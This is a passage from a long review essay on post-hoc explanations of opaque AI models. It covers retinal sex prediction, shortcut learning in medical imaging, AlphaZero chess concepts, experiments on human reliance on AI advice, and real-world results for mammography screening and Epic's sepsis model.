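These differences are small. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.30 means the man has more nodes in about 58% of man–woman pairs. A rough calculation suggests that all five features together would rank about 65% of pairs correctly if they were independent. Three of them describe the same network of vessels, so the real figure is probably lower. By this estimate, the five features could explain much of the small Vancouver network's performance, but at most about a third of the large network's advantage over guessing.

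It is also unclear whether either network uses the confirmed differences. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, argues that the network does, because the hypotheses came from the network alone. That doesn't follow, because men's vessels could have more branches even if the network ignored branches, and a person looking at tubes in an altered photograph could easily think of vessels. The earlier version also reports a more accurate network, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.68, but the researchers took their pictures from the simpler, less accurate network because those pictures were easier to understand.

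A Japanese team started from anatomy instead. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that predicts sex from 42 measurements, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at nine places. The formula was correct for 80.4% of 1,653 healthy eyes on the island of Kumejima. In the team's studies, women's discs were more oval than men's, their vessels were closer to the fovea and the colour around the disc was greener.

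Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4% with 97% for the network, but the 97% is an AUC, not the share of photographs it labels correctly. If the network's scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% correct labels, so the gap is probably closer to 10 points than 17, though the patient groups differ too much for an exact comparison. People can evidently measure much of the difference between men's and women's retinas, but Yamashita and colleagues still describe the features behind the network's predictions as elusive.

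The area around the optic disc looks like the best candidate for a feature that people and networks share. It differs between men and women in both the Canadian and the Japanese data, and Poplin's heatmaps often highlight the disc itself. Delavari and colleagues checked whether mild abnormalities around the disc could explain the difference in brightness. When they excluded the affected eyes, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and narrowly missed statistical significance, partly because fewer photographs were left.

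Networks may also use different parts of the eye to identify women and men. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports saliency maps for patients with diabetic eye disease. The maps highlight mainly the macula, the central region around the fovea, in women's eyes and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's. An earlier study that Delavari and colleagues describe, which used a network designed to be interpretable, also found most of the evidence for "female" at the macula and for "male" at the disc. The agreement is encouraging, but it again shows only where the evidence is, and nobody has turned it into a measurement.

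### Teaching people to see the difference

If the five features are real, people should be able to use them. Delavari and colleagues tested this with their 26 eye doctors and 31 people who had no experience of retinal photographs. Participants looked at 100 pairs of photographs and picked the man's eye in each pair. Both groups were right about 52% of the time. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with the answers. Afterwards, the doctors were right 65.9% of the time and the others 66.2%.

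The AUC measures performance on this same task, picking the man from a pair, so the scores of people and networks are directly comparable. After 15 minutes, people did about as well as the small network did on one of its two test sets, and far worse than Poplin's network. The experiment had no group that practised on the 50 pairs without hearing about the features, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with feedback, which could also have taught people cues that nobody had described.

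The doctors' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long practice. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, beginners soon did as well as professionals, so finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

### Photographs with one thing changed

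A counterfactual image shows how a photograph would have to change for the network to give a different output. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) requires that the change be small and realistic, and that the network assign high confidence to the new output. A classifier cannot generate realistic retinal images, so the method adds a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradients push the image towards the desired output while the diffusion model keeps it looking like a retina.

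Such an image may change several things at once. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) therefore used an image generator whose many settings each tend to control one visible property. They turned each setting up and down, ran the images through the classifier, and kept the settings that changed its answer most often. A panel then looked at the images and suggested what each setting changed and why it might help the prediction.

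They applied this to eight tasks on three kinds of medical image. Some of the properties were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Others had nothing to do with the body. Underexposed X-rays made one network more likely to predict an abnormality, and eye makeup made another more likely to predict a low level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In the task of predicting a person's sex, the method showed differences in the retina that were new to the panel.

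These images are better evidence about a network than a heatmap, because running the altered image through the network changes its answer. They can still mislead, since the generator may add a faint pattern along with the change people notice, and the network may be responding to that pattern. Lang and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for further study. They included social scientists on the panel because a doctor might, for example, mistake an effect of how a clinic works for a fact about patients' bodies.

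### Race in chest X-rays

That risk is greatest with race. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had not supplied training images. Radiologists knew of no sign that would allow this.

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by checking how well each one predicted race without the image. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patient's diseases gave 0.61, as did breast density, which might have explained a similar result for mammograms. The networks did far better than any of these. When the researchers covered parts of the images or filtered out either fine or coarse detail, the networks could still identify race.

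Such tests can show that a particular explanation is not enough, but they don't identify the real one. The signal also seems to be spread across the whole image, so a heatmap wouldn't help much.

In 2024, William Lotter found a partial explanation in how hospitals take the images. In two widely used collections of chest X-rays, technical settings for taking and processing an image affected the race that a network predicted, and those settings differed between groups of patients. The networks may therefore be partly detecting differences in how hospitals imaged people. Lotter then adjusted for these differences without using patients' race, which reduced a known tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease in underserved groups. His results show that a network can detect something real and very predictive that is not a property of the patient's body.

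### Correct for the wrong reason

Other networks that seemed remarkably capable turned out to rely almost entirely on shortcuts. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that were extremely good at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, as long as the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Researchers had typically taken the images of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis.

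Accuracy fell sharply at other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, and generated counterfactuals also altered these areas. A highlighted marker would be weak evidence by itself, since in experiments with planted shortcuts, maps have highlighted tags the network did not use. Here the highlighting was consistent with the drop in accuracy and with what was known about the data. DeGrave and colleagues add that testing at a new hospital is not always enough, because the same shortcut may work there too.

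In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues showed how easily networks learn shortcuts by choosing a task that should be impossible. They trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Avoiding either is not thought to leave a visible sign in the knee, so the networks must have used a shortcut. The images also contained information about the clinic and the patient's sex and race, among other things, all of which can be related to diet. Hill and colleagues found that none of these alone explained the result, so removing one would not have solved the problem.

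The beer network has the same AUC as Delavari's retinal network had on the Vancouver photographs. Judged by this score alone, the two findings would look equally good.

Other evidence distinguishes the retinal studies from the knee study. The Vancouver photographs came from one hospital department and showed equal numbers of men and women, so recognising the hospital could not have helped the network predict sex. The retinal hypotheses also involved properties of the eye that researchers could measure in new patients without the network, and some of the predictions were correct. The knee study has no equivalent test, because no property of the knee is a plausible sign that someone drinks beer.

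Hill's shortcut was easy to suspect because the task was absurd. If the same network had predicted a future heart attack with the same AUC, many people would probably have believed it.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Chess is a better place to check whether a model has learned something experts don't know, because players can play out a move and see whether it works. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to the best human players.

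Researchers represented an idea as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They looked for directions that used as few neurons as possible and were more active in the line of play AlphaZero chose than in the alternatives it rejected. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The idea also had to be teachable, so they checked whether examples of it helped another program that didn't yet have it.

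To check the method, the researchers used it to find directions in AlphaZero's activations for ideas that already have names in chess. Shifting the activations in those directions could make AlphaZero better at puzzles about those ideas, which suggests that the directions affect its moves.

Four grandmasters learned the new ideas from examples, without anyone putting the ideas into words. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero preferred.

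| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle from the first set, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which drew a pawn forward, and then moved it back. The advanced pawn left the opponent's king weaker, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the solution.

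All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are tiny and there was no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing what a computer would do. The score could also underestimate what they learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero and doesn't show that they began to win more games.

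### From the model to the world

In each of these cases, someone hopes to learn about eyes, lungs or chess by studying a model. Nick Oh earlier defended using post-hoc explanations this way, provided that scientists test the resulting hypotheses. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) explain why those tests would still be necessary even if explanation methods became perfect.

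They argue that neither of two checks shows whether a model reaches its answers in a way that matches how the world produces the outcomes. The first check compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes to find out whether the model is reliable. The second examines only the model to find out whether an explanation of it is faithful. Improving either check would give a better test of reliability or faithfulness, but it wouldn't supply this missing information.

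The network that predicted pneumonia by recognising hospitals made good predictions at the hospitals it was trained on. A perfectly faithful explanation of those predictions would have pointed to the metal token in the scan, but it would be wrong to conclude that metal tokens cause pneumonia.

Oh and Jin build on the philosopher Emily Sullivan's distinction between explaining how something could happen and explaining how it actually happens. Sullivan argues that a model can be useful to science without resembling the thing it predicts, if something outside the model connects the two. Oh and Jin agree that a model can suggest a possible explanation, but they add that even this needs outside support, because a description of a network does not separate the features that matter in the world from accidents of the training data. The support could come from existing theory, similar systems that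 scientists already understand, or an experiment on the thing the model predicts.

Their argument is about claims of cause and mechanism, and they do not object to using a model only for prediction. A reliable model can justify believing that a photograph shows a man's eye, whatever the reason for its output.

A faithful explanation of a reliable model could still support a more modest conclusion. If a network relied only on the number of vessel branches and kept predicting sex correctly in new patients, then branch number and sex would have to be related in those patients. But nobody has an explanation of the retinal network that is faithful enough to support this inference, and it is easier to test the relationship by counting branches directly than to prove that the network relies on their number.

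The counting confirmed that men's vessels have slightly more branches on average, but it did not show why. In the earlier version of their study, Delavari and colleagues suggest that the male retina may use more energy and so need a richer blood supply. Testing this would require measuring how much oxygen the retina uses, which neither the network nor the photographs can show.

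## Experiments on people using model outputs

Scientists can test an idea from a network before anyone acts on it, but a doctor or recruiter usually has to accept or reject a single output immediately. Experiments on such decisions measure whether people reach better answers and whether explanations help them.

### Agreeing at the right times

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. One can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of someone who distrusts a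 bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

People's average trust in a model and their average rate of agreement with it don't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two doctors could each accept 80 of its answers, with one accepting only the correct answers and the other accepting 60 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones.

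| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Accepts 64, rejects 16 | Accepts 16, rejects 4 | 68 |
| Doctor B | Accepts 76, rejects 4 | Accepts 4, rejects 16 | 92 |

Doctor A accepts four-fifths of both the right and the wrong answers, and could expect the same result from rejecting a fifth of the answers at random. Accepting every answer would have given 80 correct decisions. Doctor B does better than the model because most of the answers Doctor B rejects are wrong.

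Accuracy can also mislead, because an explanation that only makes people accept more answers will look helpful whenever the model is right most of the time. If Doctor A began to accept 90% of all answers without getting any better at spotting mistakes, the number of correct decisions would rise from 68 to 74.

A stricter goal is complementarity, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that even this standard is relative. An unskilled person and an inaccurate model can meet it and still make many mistakes.

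### Advice without explanations

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them extra for each correct answer. For each of 16 reviews, workers gave a first answer, saw a system's prediction, and could then change their answer. Half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction, according to LIME.

There were only two possible answers, so whenever a worker and the system disagreed, one of them was right. The table shows how often workers switched to the system's answer in those cases.

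| | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Prediction and highlights | 38.9% | 30.6% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without highlights, workers were about as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one. They resisted correct advice almost as much as wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take their resistance to wrong advice as a sign that they could tell it was wrong.

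Buijsman argues from such experiments that accuracy alone does not secure good outcomes, and describes this system as 86% accurate. That was its accuracy on hotel reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that exactly half of the predictions were wrong. A worker who followed every prediction would have scored 50%, so the workers were sensible to hesitate. The experiment shows that they could not tell when to follow the system, but it does not show that they failed to use good advice.

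The highlights may have helped a little, but the increase in switches to correct answers barely reached statistical significance, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose candidates for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at maths. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, the first 12 as practice with feedback. Some worked alone, while others got recommendations from a system, and he told them roughly how accurate it was.

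| System's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

This experiment is weak evidence that recruiters do worse with a better system, though people often cite it for that claim. On the decision whether to interview someone, the groups with the 75% and 85% systems differed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The group with the 85% system did worse on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but that evidence was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The difference in time is much more convincing. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about 11 seconds less on each application, which supports Dell'Acqua's idea that people pay less attention when a system seems good.

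The table's figures are also odd when taken together. In a yes-or-no task, they imply that recruiters accepted nearly half of the 85% system's mistakes but only about 5% of the 75% system's. The 5% would be remarkably low for people who misjudged 28% of applications without help.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He notes that the instructions used slightly different words to praise the two systems, so the stated percentages may not have caused the effect. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, stated accuracy made little difference. People agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

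Collins draws the opposite lesson from Dell'Acqua's results and would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. Recruiters with the system that was 85% accurate would have matched its accuracy by following it, but they overruled it often enough that they were right 74% of the time.

### Explanations that make people agree

Many studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the system in those studies was usually more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. Like Doctor A, they could have improved just by agreeing with the system more often.

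Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the system were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation: words highlighted by LIME, a phrase one of the researchers had picked, or a short written argument.

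On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the system was right 84% of the time. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time. On the other tasks, people and the system together also did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain.

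The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations were about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

The problem is clearest in the logic questions, for which one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the system chose a wrong option, people read a reasonable-sounding argument for it. These arguments had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers, so the experiment tested the effect of plausible explanations, whether or not they were faithful.

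Telling people how accurate a system is may be more useful than showing them a heatmap that highlights words. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, separating how much people relied on the system from how well they chose when to rely on it. People who saw heatmaps and people who were told the system's accuracy were about equally good at relying on it the right amount, but those who were told the accuracy were better at choosing which predictions to follow.

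### Mazes and answers that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people often sensibly ignore explanations because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated system named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also gave a path from the start to that exit. When the system was wrong, the path went through a wall.

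They varied the effort in several ways:

- **Size of the maze.** A path drawn on the maze made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and also improved accuracy.
- **Form of the explanation.** The same path written out as "left, up, right" and so on did no better than no explanation, even in the largest mazes.
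- **Visibility of mistakes.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results fit the suggestion well. Following a line drawn through a large maze and checking whether it crosses a wall is much easier than finding the exit. Reading a highlighted beer review takes almost as long as reading one without highlights.

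Unlike most explanations of a model, a path through a maze proves that the exit is right if it crosses no wall, however the system found the exit. In this experiment, the researchers simulated the system and drew the paths themselves, so the paths could not reflect a real model's reasons. An explanation can therefore help people by letting them check the answer, even if it reveals nothing about the model's reasons.

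An explanation can also be faithful without helping a person check the output. A perfectly faithful heatmap of a retina might highlight the optic disc, but a doctor could not use it to confirm that the eye belongs to a man. Attributions, which rate the importance of features, usually have this weakness. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on explanations, concludes that attributions rarely lead people to rely on a model appropriately or help a person and a model together do better than either alone.

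Another approach is to make people think before they agree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to do this, such as making people wait to see the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct predictions.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) gave people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in both. People can check the answers to both tasks themselves, so the results may not carry over to reading medical scans.

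The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) at Northwestern University has adapted SHAP to highlight information that the person making the decision lacks.

### Clinicians and the pooled results

Explanations have added little in the better-controlled medical experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the gain from the prediction may have come from practice.

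*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a more positive result. Explanations made diagnoses more accurate, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians agree more often would have improved accuracy.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a system that they had deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly, according to *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on how language models read urological images. Experiments give little reason to rely on explanations to expose such a bias, though they could in principle. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a board game and a simulated radiology task.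 None reduced over-reliance and some increased it, although people finished faster.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combines more than 300 measured effects. Ferrario and colleagues cite it as finding that people with a system's help can outperform people without it, but that complementarity is hard to achieve. According to *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a summary by the design agency Big Medium, neither explanations nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference on average.

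An average of zero could combine cases like the large mazes, where explanations help, with cases like the logic questions, where they help when the answer is right and harm when it is wrong. The meta-analysis is still a good reason not to expect a benefit from adding an explanation by default.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, much as Bansal's team did by hand for the logic questions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people tended to believe long written explanations that seemed plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic.

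A large experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested three features of a model's answers separately. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The summary also reports less over-reliance when answers cited sources, and when the explanation of a wrong answer contained an inconsistency. Sources and inconsistencies both give readers something to check.

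The same review describes a test of three interventions meant to improve how people rely on language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), one of the newest experiments, at first looks more encouraging. It used a system that draws on several kinds of input and gave either one overall recommendation or a separate one for each kind. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with a single recommendation and 3.8 points with separate ones.

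But people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which could be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. This is what would happen if Doctor A simply agreed more often with a model that is usually right.

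### What people say and what they do

People tend to like explanations more than the effect on their performance justifies. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM heatmaps highly for trust and ease of understanding. A similar kind of map hardly changed the neurosurgeons' accuracy, though they were a different group using a different method.

Bansal and colleagues measured both participants' ratings of the system's help and their accuracy in one experiment. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the help useful when the system gave explanations based on phrases a researcher had chosen, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the logic questions. Accuracy was not significantly higher with the explanations on any of the three tasks.

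People's reports of how much they rely on a system are only a moderate guide to what they do. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on a system did follow its advice more often, but their self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the system's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. These are correlations, so they do not show that reading the evidence makes people more cautious.

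*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) reports that 17 of the 22 health professionals interviewed worried about systems that give wrong answers with great confidence. One surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer. A convincing explanation could make the answer even harder to question.

Measures that make people question a system may be unpopular. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

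## How unexplained systems have performed in use

A hospital or weather service can count how often a system is right even if it cannot find out why. The conclusions the count supports depend on how many cases it includes and what kind they are.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure. If each case had the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

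(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, 3,000 cases without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. Supporting a rate below 1 in a million would require three million cases without a failure.

The bound holds for a network that nobody understands, but only if future cases resemble the ones in the record. If just 30 of the 3,000 patients were under 40, the same formula gives a much weaker bound for patients of that age, about 10%. Cases that share a cause of failure also count for less, since a thousand scans from one machine don't show how the system performs on scans from others. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take years if the possible mistake is a missed cancer.

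### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the best evidence about an unexplained system in medicine comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

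| | With the program | Two radiologists, no program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

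Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers set out to show that the new procedure's interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the old one's. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure narrowly met that goal. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

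The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of the additional cancers would probably not have shown themselves before the next screening. The rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the group with the program, while that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the confidence interval. The next round would presumably have found some of the additional cancers at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper argues for a genuine benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but none of these figures measures deaths.

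Trials must also be very large to detect differences in rare outcomes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without. Even with that many women, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Because the researchers assigned women to the groups at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the procedure without knowing what the program responds to. But at least one radiologist also read every examination, so the trial doesn't show how well the program would do by itself. It also doesn't show how well a later version would do.

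### What the radiologists saw

The radiologists saw a score, and The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the program also highlighted suspicious findings in the images.

Such a highlight is a post-hoc explanation only in a weak sense, since it shows where the suspected cancer is but not which property of the tissue raised the score. It is more useful as something to check, like a path drawn through a maze, because a radiologist can look at the spot and judge it independently. Because the trial had only two groups, its results cannot separate the effect of the highlights from the effects of the scores and the change in how readings were assigned.

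An AI program can also give a correct risk score but mark the wrong place on the image. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers, taken with a technique that shows the breast in layers. An AI program had marked the site of the cancer in 16 cases and a different site in 11. It had given those 11 cases an intermediate or high risk score, so the warnings were correct despite the misplaced marks. The sample is small and contains only cancers that screening had failed to catch, so it doesn't show how often marks are wrong in general.

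### A sepsis model that failed outside tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, the American company Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although its formula was proprietary.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. The developer's figure was 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one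 alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis had both been flagged by the model and not received antibiotics in time. This is the group an alert could help most.

Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which is not the definition that matters to patients. A system's track record measures how well its outputs agree with a chosen label, and they can agree well even when that label doesn't matter to the people treating patients.

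Another problem is that the model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore scored the model on 77,582 stays in three ways, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
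|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those that also came before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The model did no better than chance before doctors had ordered any antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate test. Its apparent skill seems to have come largely from doctors who had already noticed that something was wrong. Earlier predictions are also based on less data, which could explain part of the drop in performance.

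Testing exposed the failure, and the researchers did not need the formula to do it. Kamran and colleagues guessed at the model's reason and used that guess to decide which predictions to leave out. An explanation could have raised the same suspicion much sooner. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with a fixed weight for each, so a doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have asked whether the score would be useful before treatment. The company kept the weights private, but even if hospitals had seen them, they would still have had to test the model to learn that its AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

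In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and is therefore harder to interpret than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC that ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the study counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remain common. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the new version flags don't have sepsis.

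Even this record depends on what counts as a case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 using every score. The lower figure applies to a doctor who looks at a single score at an arbitrary time.

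A system may stay in use despite bad results. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Weather forecasts at ECMWF

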